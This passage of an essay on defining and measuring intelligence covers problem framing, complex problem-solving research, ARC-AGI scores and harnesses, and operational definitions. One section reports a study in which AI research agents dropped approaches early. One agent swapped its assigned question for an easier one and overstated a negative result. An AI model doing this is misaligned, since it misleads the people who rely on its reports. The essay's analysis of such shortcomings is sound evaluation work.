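A solver's ability can also come from its equipment, as in Chen's example of a person inside a superhumanly strong and precise robot. Two people can be compared fairly if both are given the robot, but this doesn't settle who deserves the credit for what a person and a robot do together.

One way to tell how much of a result is due to the person is to have different people use the same tool. Suppose a good planner and a bad one each use the robot to rescue someone from a collapsed building. Both can lift the beams, but the good planner lifts them in a safer order, and that difference is due to the planner. If a grandmaster and a beginner each play whatever moves a chess program suggests, they will play equally well, so neither deserves credit for the moves. Chen's robot is probably in between, because such precise movement would require software that solves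 part of the problem.

It also matters who made the tool. Engineers who designed aircraft faster than a falcon solved a difficult problem and deserve credit for it, even though the engines do the flying. A pilot who only learned to operate the aircraft deserves less credit. Chollet's formula would presumably give a similar result, since equipment that somebody else installed before training is part of the system's priors.

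### When only the results matter

People who use a system, or compete with it, often have little reason to care how it got its ability. A patient needs a correct diagnosis whether the program trained on a thousand scans or a billion, and Kasparov lost his match to Deep Blue regardless of how it chose its moves. Chollet accepts that performance is the right measure when people only want a system to do a task exactly as they first specified it.

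A system's history matters when the task changes. Chen imagines a bank that uses AI to decide who should get a loan. The system does extremely well on people like those in its training data, such as Japanese men aged 25 to 40, but does little better than guessing when a 50-year-old American applies. If the bank had known how the system was trained, it would have had reason to expect this.

Testing it on a wider range of applicants would do the same, which is the strongest point in favour of judging by results. Block's machine cannot reply once the hour is over, and if the rules of the card game change, Slow will probably take longer than Quick to play well again. These are also differences in what the systems can do, so tests with new problems and limited time would reveal them. But such tests can be expensive, and some of the problems may not have come up yet, so the system's history is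 often the best evidence available. For example, a teacher who learns that a student saw the exam paper in advance has reason to doubt the mark without setting another exam.

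## Does solving given problems cover finding and framing them?

An exam tests how well students answer questions that somebody else chose. The builders of the maze-walkers Follower and Mapper likewise set the goal of reaching the flag. In Newell and Simon's account, a problem comes with a goal, or at least a test for recognising one. But much of what people admire in scientists and architects happens earlier, when they notice that something is worth doing and work out what would count as success.

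### Designing a house

In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) tried to extend the account to cases like these. He listed six features of a well-structured problem. It has a definite test for any proposed solution. The solver can represent every state it might reach, every move it might consider and everything it might learn. If the solver acts in the real world, it can predict the effects exactly. All of this takes a practical amount of computation.

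Designing a house has almost none of these features. The client gives a number of rooms and a budget but doesn't define a good house. Nobody could list every material an architect might consider, from reinforced concrete to ice and camel hides. The architect also can't fully predict from the plans how the building will turn out. Some of Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs leaked, for example.

Simon's architect copes by breaking the job into parts. Thinking about the house brings to mind its structure, then the utilities that are part of it, and then the heating. By this stage the task is fairly precise. The heating must keep the rooms at 70°F when it is −5°F outside, given how fast the walls lose heat, and an engineer can check a proposed system against that requirement. The client never mentioned these temperatures, so the architect had to get them from memory or a handbook. The architect alternates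 between solving a small, well-structured problem and remembering something that changes what the problem is.

The parts of designing a house become well structured, but the job remains ill structured "in the large", as Simon put it. A decision about heating may undo an earlier one about windows, and the finished plans may break a forgotten requirement. An architect who starts with the front of the house will produce a different design from one who starts with the rooms.

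Simon concluded that AI didn't need any fundamentally new mechanism for such problems. A program like GPS might handle them if it also had a large memory that kept revising the problem. He and John Hayes had already written a program that read simple puzzle instructions in English and turned them into a form a solver like GPS could use, a job GPS left to people.

Some critics held that the real problem solving lies in giving a problem its structure. Simon replied that, if so, only the first in a series of similar tasks would be a problem, since the rest could reuse the same structure. His reply shows that solving a structured problem can be hard too, but not that structuring it takes the same ability. The architect in his example also relies heavily on knowledge from earlier building. The architect's handbook covers heating because people have long built houses in cold places, and it would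 help much less with the first house on Mars.

### Wicked problems

Rittel and Webber (1973) argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* that some problems never acquire a proper test for a solution. They called nearly all public policy questions "wicked", meaning tricky rather than immoral, and contrasted them with "tame" problems, such as solving an equation or forcing checkmate in five moves.

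Poverty is one of their examples. If people are poor because they lack skills, the problem lies in the schools, but if they are poor because they are ill, it lies in the health service. Each description of the problem already suggests a remedy, so planners can't define the problem first and solve it afterwards.

Planners also can't easily tell whether they have succeeded. Suppose a city hires more police to reduce street crime, and both arrests and offences go up. Supporters can point to the arrests, or claim that crime would otherwise have risen more, while opponents can point to the offences. The effects of a policy may continue for decades, and planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience, rather than when they reach a solution. They also can't experiment freely, for example by building a freeway just to see how it works.

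Rittel and Webber add that wicked problems can't be grouped into classes that are solved the same way. Two cities planning subways may look alike, but one difference, such as how people commute, may matter more than all the similarities. If they are right, the definition of intelligence lacks both a problem class and a success criterion for much of what governments do.

That conclusion seems too strong. People who disagree about the best route for a subway can still agree that a line with no passengers was a mistake. Officials can try a new curriculum in some schools and compare the results with others, even though the trial has lasting effects on the pupils. A success criterion that only identifies clear failures can distinguish a competent planner from a hopeless one, but it won't rank two competent planners with different values.

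### Art students and a table of objects

Psychologists have also tried to measure problem finding directly. In the 1960s, Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi studied 31 male students at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago. They gave each student 27 objects and asked him to arrange some of them into a still life and draw it. Some students quickly picked a few objects and started drawing. Others handled many objects, examined them closely, chose unusual ones, and kept changing the composition after they started drawing. The researchers treated this exploration as a sign of problem finding.

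Judges tended to find the explorers' drawings more original. About seven years later, the researchers found a correlation of about 0.3 between the students' exploration and their success as artists. With only 31 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.59, so the true relationship could be fairly strong or absent. Even a real relationship might exist only because keen students both explored more and worked harder at their careers. The task was also narrower than finding a problem from nothing, since the researchers had already chosen the objects and asked for a drawing.

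An artist's success depends on critics and galleries, and Csikszentmihalyi later included such judges in his theory of creativity. As Liu (1996) presents the theory, a person varies what a culture already contains, and a "field" of other people selects which variations to keep. On this view, there may be no way to tell whether a problem was well chosen until others have seen the result.

### Running a simulated town

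In the 1970s the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues began to study how people handle problems with vague or conflicting goals. Dörner and Funke (2017), in *Complex Problem Solving*, describe his best-known simulation, in which each participant played the mayor of a small town called Lohhausen. Dörner's group found that intelligence tests did not predict who would govern well. The better mayors stayed calm and switched easily between analysing details and looking at the whole situation.

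Later researchers moved to much smaller systems, partly because one long session gives only one unreliable score.

| Simulation | Size | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Lohhausen | More than 2,000 variables | Govern a town for ten simulated years, in about ten hours |
| Tailorshop | About 20 variables | Run a shirt factory, usually for 12 simulated months after six months of practice |
| MicroDYN | Usually two or three inputs and about as many outputs | Explore several systems for a few minutes each, then control each one for four steps |

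A MicroDYN system might have three inputs called handball training A, B and C. A participant can increase only A, see which outputs change, then do the same with B and C. Funke, Fischer and Holt (2017), in *When Less Is Less*, point out that this strategy solves nearly every such system, but they doubt that a business consultant could restructure a company by varying one thing at a time. Dörner and Funke prefer to call these short tasks "dynamic problem solving". But the short format made large surveys practical, and Greiff and Martin (2014), in *What you see is what you (don't) get*, note that the international PISA study tested complex problem solving among 15-year-olds in more than 40 countries.

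*Complex problem solving and intelligence* (Stadler, Becker and colleagues, 2015) combined 47 studies with 13,740 participants and found an average correlation of 0.43 between intelligence and performance in simulations. Chen cites this figure in favour of defining intelligence as the ability to solve complex problems. *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance* (Süß and Kretzschmar, 2018) gives the 95% confidence interval for that average as 0.37 to 0.49, and reports that the correlation was 0.58 for the short systems but only 0.34 for realistic ones like Tailorshop.

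A correlation of 0.43 means that the two measures share about 18% of their variance. That is good evidence against Dörner's early view that intelligence test scores are unrelated to performance on complex problems, but it doesn't show that the two abilities are the same. It doesn't show that they are separate either, because measurement error lowers correlations. Funke and colleagues cite two studies that allowed for this error and found correlations of 0.76 and 0.86 between Tailorshop and reasoning. In two other studies, Tailorshop scores still correlated modestly with job performance (0.22 and 0.29) after the researchers controlled for reasoning. So the realistic simulations may measure something that reasoning tests don't, although business knowledge could explain some of it.

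The figure is even less informative about choosing goals. Süß and Kretzschmar explain that researchers need a well-defined goal to score everyone by the same standard, but that people rarely have a single, well-defined goal in real life. If the goal is vague, a participant may pursue something sensible and still get a low score. The mayor of Lohhausen had to decide what a thriving town would be, whereas a person controlling a MicroDYN system makes no such decision. Researchers made the tests more reliable partly by removing the need for participants to frame the problem themselves.

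### AI agents with a research question

AI agents have recently taken on a task somewhere between these extremes. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the tabular data a model receives has changed in character. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and separate funds for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

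The agents searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers with almost no technical help, but the reviewers gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the researchers' own early ideas. The agents went wrong after those ideas did badly in small tests. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could work. Its reviewer called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

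Both agents could also ask a separate AI reviewer for criticism. The reviewer never recommended accepting a draft, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. They finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. In Simon's terms, they did well on problems that were well structured in the small, but they didn't revise the larger problem when the evidence gave them reason to.

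Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some members of their team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably. The agents had to submit a paper, so they couldn't just report failure. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made many of the same mistakes on the question about data, which makes it less likely that the results were due to one model or its software. But the team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, so the results may not hold for better systems.

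The experiment tested whether agents could reframe a question, not whether they could find one, because people had supplied both questions. OpenAI likewise said in September 2026 that people still set its research priorities. That statement describes how the company divides the work, but it doesn't show that its models would set priorities badly.

### Is framing a problem just another problem?

A defender of the definition can reply that choosing a good question is itself a problem, so the definition already covers framing. The states would be possible questions, and the operators would be ways of changing them, such as narrowing the goal or looking at different data. But the defender would still have to specify a problem class and a success criterion for choosing a question.

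Judging a solver by whether it can answer the question it chooses would reward easy questions. A solver could get full marks by asking what 2 + 2 is. The agent that replaced "build a detector" with "show that no detector works" had also switched to a question it thought it could answer.

Expert judgement is a better criterion, but experts often disagree. Kirgis and colleagues, who used this criterion, report that when NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If the conference had repeated the process, it would have rejected about half of the papers it accepted. Those reviewers were judging finished work, and judging a question before anyone has tried to answer it is presumably harder.

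A third criterion is how useful the answer turns out to be. This is closest to what people mean by a good question, but they may have to wait decades to learn how useful an answer is, and they still have to agree on what counts as useful. Choosing among these criteria also looks like framing, so the reply seems to lead to an endless series of problems about problems.

The series can stop when somebody already wants something. Suppose a person wants the flag in the middle of a maze and, instead of looking for a route, asks someone in a nearby tower to lower it on a rope. They have reframed the problem, but the test is still whether they get the flag. Similarly, the architect's client can reject a design even if they couldn't have described the right one in advance. So the definition can cover reframing if the problem class includes loosely stated requests and success means satisfying whoever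 made them. The agents' task was a loosely stated request, and they failed it by a standard the original researchers could apply.

Many cases of problem finding serve a wider aim. A biologist who wants to cure a disease can choose a good or a bad question about it, even if nobody can tell which for years. Deciding whether an aim is worth pursuing is different when no wider aim exists to judge it by. McCarthy's definition leaves out such decisions because it concerns only achieving goals. This may fit everyday usage fairly well. The philosopher John Rawls imagined a man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns. Most people would find this a strange way to spend a life, but Rawls described the man as otherwise intelligent.

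## What did ARC-AGI measure, and what happened when systems solved it?

The latest version of ARC-AGI is one of the few tests that leave the solver to work out what would count as success, which is part of framing a problem. Chollet published the first version in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), alongside his definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. Nobody can calculate his formula exactly, but anyone can give the same unfamiliar puzzles to people and machines and compare the results. By September 2026 one AI model had scored 95% or more on all three versions, though on the third only with help that some people think shouldn't count.

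### One puzzle, step by step

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The table shows a one-row simplification of one of Chollet's puzzles, where R is a red square, B is a blue one and a dot is an empty one.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First example | R · · · B | · · · R B |
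| Second example | · B · · R | · B R · · |
| Third example | R · · B · · | · · R B · · |
| Test | · B · · · · R | ? |

A solver first has to see two objects on an empty background. Comparing the inputs with the outputs then shows that blue never moves. "Move red three squares right" fits the first example but not the second, where red moves two squares left. "Slide red towards blue until they touch" fits all three, so in the test red should stop just to the right of blue.

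Real puzzles use two-dimensional grids of up to 30 by 30 squares and up to ten colours. The solver has to decide the height and width of the answer as well as its contents, and a single wrong square makes the answer wrong. Chollet's original rules allowed three attempts, and the solver learned only whether each one was correct.

To compare people and machines fairly, Chollet listed the knowledge that the puzzles assume. Solvers need to know that objects hold together, still exist when hidden, and can affect one another by touching. They also need to count to about ten and recognise simple geometry, such as symmetry or the difference between inside and outside. It also helps to see some changes as purposeful, such as a line that turns at obstacles to reach a target. Developmental psychologists call this core knowledge and think people have it from birth or very early childhood. The puzzles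 use no words or pictures of real things.

Chollet published 800 puzzles and kept another 200 hidden for testing. A hidden set stops builders from solving the puzzles themselves and storing the answers, as the builders of Block's conversation machine did. Most of the puzzles are handmade because Chollet worried that if a program generated them, as in the C-test, a solver could do well just by figuring out how the program worked.

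Chollet first checked the puzzles' difficulty informally and found that at least one of three people with high IQs could solve each one. In 2024, Solim LeGris and colleagues gave the public puzzles to 1,729 people and found that the average person solved 76% of the 400 training puzzles and 64% of the 400 harder evaluation puzzles. Nearly every puzzle was solved by at least one person. When people claim that humans can solve all of ARC-AGI, they usually mean that somebody can solve each puzzle, not that a typical person can solve them all.

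### From trial and error to o3

The first public contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winning program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of handwritten operations, and most of the best programs of the next three years worked similarly. In 2024 Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up the ARC Prize, which offered $600,000 to the first team to reach 85%. No team did, but the best score rose from 33% to 55.5%. Much of the progress came from neural networks that trained further on each puzzle's examples before answering it. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) cites the unclaimed prize as strong evidence that "the solution does not yet exist".

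That same month, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computation. It was a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, had scored about 5%. Chollet called the result a breakthrough, but wrote that passing the test did not make a system an AGI and that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles.

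ARC Prize (2025) later claimed that its benchmark was the only one to identify when AI moved beyond "pure memorization". In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation describes what reasoning models achieved as "non-zero fluid intelligence". Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems rather than rely on existing knowledge, so the foundation is claiming only that models like o3 have some of this ability. Even this claim assumes that a system without the ability couldn't have passed the benchmark.

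### Longer rules, then games without instructions

Version 2, released in March 2025, kept the coloured grids but made the rules more complicated. A puzzle might require applying several rules in sequence, or interpreting a shape as a symbol for something else. People took about five minutes on an average puzzle, compared with 30 seconds in version 1. More than 400 untrained people tried the puzzles, and the average participant solved roughly 60% of those they attempted.

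Version 3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games, which the foundation calls environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing explains what the keys do or how to win. An AI model is told only that it is playing a game and should try to win. It has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. Each game has several levels, and the later ones require the player to combine what it learned earlier. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help.

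The designer still sets the winning position in advance, so the player has to discover the goal but doesn't have to choose one.

The foundation also changed the success criterion. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) explains that in the preview contest, a program could make up to 96,000 moves in a game, and the number of moves only broke ties. The two best entries explored as many moves as they could in the hope of finding a winning combination, and scored 12.58% and 6.71%. The final version makes this approach expensive by comparing the number of moves with a human baseline:

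score for a level = (baseline moves / moves used)²

The ratio can't exceed 1.15. An agent that needs twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. An agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck therefore scores 6/15, or 40%. One that finishes the whole game but takes twice as many moves on every level scores 25%. The first agent scores higher because the formula prioritizes efficiency, in line with Chollet's definition, though many people would call the second agent the better player.

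The scoring counts only moves made in the game, so a model can think for any length of time between moves, or consider thousands of possible sequences, without losing marks.

The foundation asked ten members of the public to try each game and kept the games that at least two people finished. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among people who completed it, which excludes anyone who gave up. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that the average person would score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) estimated from the foundation's records that the average tester would have scored 48%.

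### The scores

The table lists selected results, with the human figures first for each version. The AI scores come from different sets of puzzles, as the last column shows.

| Version | Date | Solver | Score | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2024 | Average person | 64% | Public evaluation set |
| 1 | 2024 | Best human result: puzzles that at least one person solved | 99% | All public puzzles |
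| 1 | 2020 | Winner of the first contest | about 20% | Hidden set |
| 1 | December 2024 | o3 | 75.7%; 87.5% with more computation | Semi-private set |
| 1 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | OpenAI's own table |
| 2 | 2025 | Average person | about 60% | Puzzles they attempted |
| 2 | 2025 | Best human result: puzzles that at least two people solved | 100% | Puzzles the foundation kept |
| 2 | May 2025 | o3, as released | 3.0% | Semi-private set |
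| 2 | Late 2025 | NVARC, the contest winner | 24% | Hidden set |
| 2 | Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | Verified by ARC Prize |
| 2 | Late 2025 | Poetiq's system, built on Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | Verified by ARC Prize |
| 2 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | OpenAI's own table |
| 3 | 2026 | Average person | 48% | OpenAI's estimate |
| 3 | 2026 | Best human result: games that at least two people finished | 100% | Games the foundation kept |
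| 3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Semi-private set |
| 3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Semi-private set, official harness |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Semi-private set, Standard harness |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Semi-private set, Provider Adapter |

The semi-private set is for commercial models that run on their developers' computers. The foundation doesn't publish these puzzles, but it has to send them to the developer's system, so there is a small risk that they will leak. The foundation tests contest entries on a separate hidden set.

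The systems tested on version 2 also differed widely in cost. ARC Prize reported that Opus 4.5 cost $2.20 per puzzle and Poetiq's system cost $30. Poetiq had added software that made the model write a program for each puzzle, test it and revise it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found similar cycles of testing and revision in many of that year's best systems.

### Why did one model score both 62.7% and 99.9%?

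A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. In version 3, it shows the model each new position, passes the model's moves to the game and determines what the model can remember. OpenAI studied the harness in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol was doing badly on the test. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from the record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

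OpenAI changed two settings. The first kept the model's reasoning from move to move, and the second, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests of Astra with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model can keep only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that OpenAI built for its own models, including retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize tried six levels of reasoning effort with each harness. Four of them were:

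| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory made far more difference than reasoning effort. With the Standard harness, the model even did better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

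The two columns describe different systems. The first is a model that has to decide after every move what information to keep for later moves. The second is the same model with OpenAI's memory software. Adding that software is like giving the maze-walker Mapper a larger notebook.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness on the grounds that it treats all companies alike and that a future AGI should be able to manage with it. But the Provider Adapter seems better for comparing Astra with people, because the human testers remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next. It also contains no advice about the games, unlike a harness that researchers at Duke University designed around three of the public games. With the Duke harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another. ARC Prize objects that such harnesses measure their designers'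 intelligence.

News reports often set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, which exaggerates the progress because the two models used different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says the site's launch coverage made this mistake. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is a fairer comparison, and 62.7% is still above OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester. Memory software alone can't explain Astra's 99.9%, since Sol reached only 38.3% with very similar settings, even on the easier public games.

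ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI systems, because it thought the systems would need much more exploration even when they won. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize wrote that its expectation still holds for brute-force approaches, but that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people.

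The result is different when the comparison is based on money or energy. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. Human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. ARC Prize also estimated that the energy a tester's brain used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game if bought as electricity. People are far cheaper on either measure, but how much cheaper depends on whether one counts their wages or their energy.

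### Could a system pass by trying everything?

In a 2025 paper on o3, Rolf Pfister and Hansueli Jud argued that the structure of the version 1 puzzles allows mass trial and error. Every puzzle includes examples for checking a proposed rule, and the rule can be expressed as a combination of operations known in advance. A system can therefore generate huge numbers of combinations and keep one that fits the examples. They thought o3's heavy use of computation was consistent with this method. Most problems in the world don't come with a list of possible operations or an easy way to test each attempt, so in their view success at such puzzles is weak evidence of general intelligence.

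The 2020 winner shows that this approach works to some extent, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly with their length. With 100 operations, there are a million sequences of three and 10^20 sequences of ten. A machine checking a billion a second would need about 3,000 years to try every sequence of ten. Blind search should therefore do reasonably well on short rules and badly on the longer ones in version 2, unless something guides it towards promising combinations. That guidance may be a large part of what people mean by intelligence, as Newell and Simon thought.

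A program from 2026 suggests that the guidance can be fairly simple. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes the program, which has no neural network and searches for short rules using built-in detectors for patterns such as those in Chollet's list. Case and Danger report that it solved 13.33% of version 2's public evaluation puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each, and they conclude that symbolic search can show some fluid intelligence. Pfister and Jud would presumably conclude instead that the puzzles require little fluid intelligence.

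Pfister and Jud's objection has less force against version 3. A program can't test a guess about a game without using moves, and the game doesn't come with a list of possible rules. But once a model has worked out how a game behaves, it can search through imagined moves without making any real ones. In a separate test, Astra could run its own code. It wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and for predicting where the guards would move. Building those programs took more than trial and error, although they partly relied on search.

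### Specialised programs and practice

Programs can do well on the puzzles and be unable to do anything else, which is a larger difficulty for the claim about fluid intelligence. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a neural network with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that trained only on ARC data. It solved about 76% of version 1's public evaluation puzzles, and training and testing took a little over four hours on one chip. This is close to o3's lower score, though Cognizant measured its own result and o3 was tested on puzzles that OpenAI could not have seen. The network's designers built the two-dimensional layout of the grids into it and trained it on altered copies of the examples.

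The same network solved about 17% of the tasks in version 2. So specialised preparation was enough for most of version 1 but not for version 2's longer rules. On its own, then, a high score on version 1 is poor evidence of general ability. This doesn't show that o3 lacked general ability, since o3 could also write essays and prove theorems.

Large models may have had specialised preparation too. A reasoning model can now invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked, although Chollet had hoped in 2019 that nobody could easily produce new puzzles for practice. *ARC-AGI-3* estimates that repeating this process could produce millions of puzzles, and the foundation believes that leading models have trained on similar data, on purpose or by accident. Its main example is Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which in one test referred to 3 as green and 6 as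 magenta. Those are the correct colours in ARC's files, but the model's instructions mentioned neither the colours nor ARC.

This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material, but weaker evidence that practice explains its score. The colour code appears in public files, so a model could learn it without training on millions of puzzles.

For version 3, the foundation therefore published only 25 games and kept back 110, which were harder and had mostly different rules. It also had a test for overlap between games. Two games probably shared too much if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. These precautions protect against memorising the public games, but a company could still have trained its models on thousands of other small games that come without instructions.

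### Do the models find the intended rules?

In a 2025 study, Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues looked at how models reached their answers. They used ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles grouped by the idea they test, such as inside and outside. They asked several models, including o3, for both the answer and the rule in words, and compared the results with people's.

When the models received the grids as text, the best of them matched people's accuracy, but their stated rules captured the intended idea less often than people's did and sometimes relied on superficial features. In the example with the red and blue squares, a model might say that the object with the higher colour number moves towards the other one. This rule works when the squares are red and blue, but could fail if the colours changed. When the models saw the grids as images, their answers were much less accurate,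 but they often stated a good rule and then failed to apply it.

The study gives a reason to doubt that equal scores mean equal understanding, and it shows that a score can understate understanding as well as overstate it. It doesn't show directly how the models solved the puzzles, because the rule a model states may not be the one it used. People also sometimes explain their own thinking badly.

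Astra's notes from version 3 are more informative in this respect, since the model relied on them while it played. ARC Prize found that Astra recorded objects, positions and rules in its own compact notation, along with ordered plans such as extending one mechanism and then retracting another. These notes look much more like a model of the game than a list of moves that happened to work, but ARC Prize selected the examples, so they don't show how often Astra understood a game as its designer intended.

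### Are the new versions refining one idea or moving the target?

Each time systems did well, the foundation released or began planning a harder test. This resembles the AI effect that followed Deep Blue's win at chess. The foundation acknowledges part of this in *ARC-AGI-3*, which describes the aim of the series as measuring the remaining gap between AI and human-level AGI and calls that gap "definitionally a moving target". ARC Prize wrote after the 2024 contest that future versions would focus on shrinking the gap "towards zero".

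The definition behind the tests has changed much less than the tests. In 2019 Chollet tied intelligence to how efficiently a system learns, and the foundation now defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Version 1 fitted this poorly because it counted correct answers and ignored how much computation a solver used. Version 3 fits better because it measures how much experience of a game a player needs. It also requires players to explore and work out the goal, as people do when they learn something new. The change from version 1 to version 3 therefore mostly looks like the refinement of one idea, roughly as Carnap thought a concept should become more exact.

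In December 2024, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Inventing such tasks is a reasonable way to look for missing abilities, but it makes the first scores on a new version of ARC-AGI hard to interpret. If designers choose tasks because current models fail at them, a score of 0.50% at launch mainly reflects how the tasks were chosen, not how many other tasks the models would fail. Astra reached 62.7% about five months later.

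Claims about success on ARC-AGI have been more cautious than its name suggests. In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) described learning new tasks from a few examples as "a core aspect of intelligence", rather than the whole of it. After Astra's result, ARC Prize called the model a step change but wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", pointing out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The foundation had already warned at the launch of version 3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

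ARC Prize did change its rules for reporting scores. In April 2026, its policy was that official scores would not use a harness, by which it mainly meant added help such as Duke's. Since September, it has reported scores for both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. Publishing both is more informative than publishing only one, but the same organisation writes the test, sets the human baseline, decides what help is allowed and interprets the result. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that anyone assessing a definition of AGI should ask who has the authority to revise it and who benefits. ARC Prize doesn't sell AI models, which makes it more independent than OpenAI, but its contests need a test that nobody has passed.

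The next version may be harder to defend as a refinement. ARC Prize is considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. These abilities are important to measure, but an untrained member of the public can't improve an AI model in a 20-minute session. The series was created to find tasks that ordinary people find easy and machines fail, and a test of self-improvement would not do that.

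## What goes wrong when a test becomes the definition?

ARC Prize treats its puzzles as evidence about general intelligence and warns that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The psychologist Edwin Boring instead defined intelligence by the tests themselves, writing in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923) that "intelligence is what the tests test."

Boring meant his definition as a first step. Psychologists had found that people score very differently on an intelligence test, that they get about the same score when they repeat it, and that a second test ranks them in roughly the same order. So the tests were measuring something, even if nobody could yet say what. Boring called his definition narrow, wished psychologists had chosen a more technical word than "intelligence", and wanted to keep the definition only until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it.

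Boring extended this definition through correlation. If people who do well on an intelligence test also tend to do well at arithmetic, he reasoned, then arithmetic depends partly on intelligence. He took a correlation of 60% to mean that an ability is about 60% intelligence and 40% special skill. (Psychologists now square the correlation, which gives a shared variance of only 36%.) Since every test also draws on special skills, he concluded that no test measures pure intelligence, though the special skills should roughly cancel out when many different tests are added up. He also warned that running a maze doesn't count as a test of an animal's intelligence until observations show that it correlates with the other tests.

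The journalist Walter Lippmann had attacked the tests a few months earlier. In *The Mystery of the "A" Men* (1922), he wrote that numerical results make it easy to mistake an intelligence test for a foot rule. People know how to isolate the length of soldiers or bricks, but nobody had isolated intelligence in this way. In *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests* (1922), he imagined asking a committee for a one-hour test that would measure every man's athletic ability over his whole career. The committee would have to decide how much weight to give sprinting relative to wrestling, and another committee would probably choose different weights.

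### Does every test define a new kind of intelligence?

If intelligence is whatever a test measures, two tests define two kinds of intelligence. This is the standard objection to operational definitions, which define a concept by the procedure for measuring it. The physicist Percy Bridgman, who popularized them in the 1920s, accepted that length measured with a rod and length measured with light signals are strictly two concepts. Having two concepts of length does little harm in physics because the two methods agree wherever both work, but intelligence tests agree much less closely.

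The definition also turns reasonable doubts into contradictions. Chen notes that IQ scores rose by 5 to 25 points per generation, a trend known as the Flynn effect, and that many researchers don't believe people became that much more intelligent. If intelligence is the score, then by definition they did. Test publishers also recalculate the average from time to time, so a person who gives the same answers can get a lower score under the new tables and would, by this definition, have become less intelligent.

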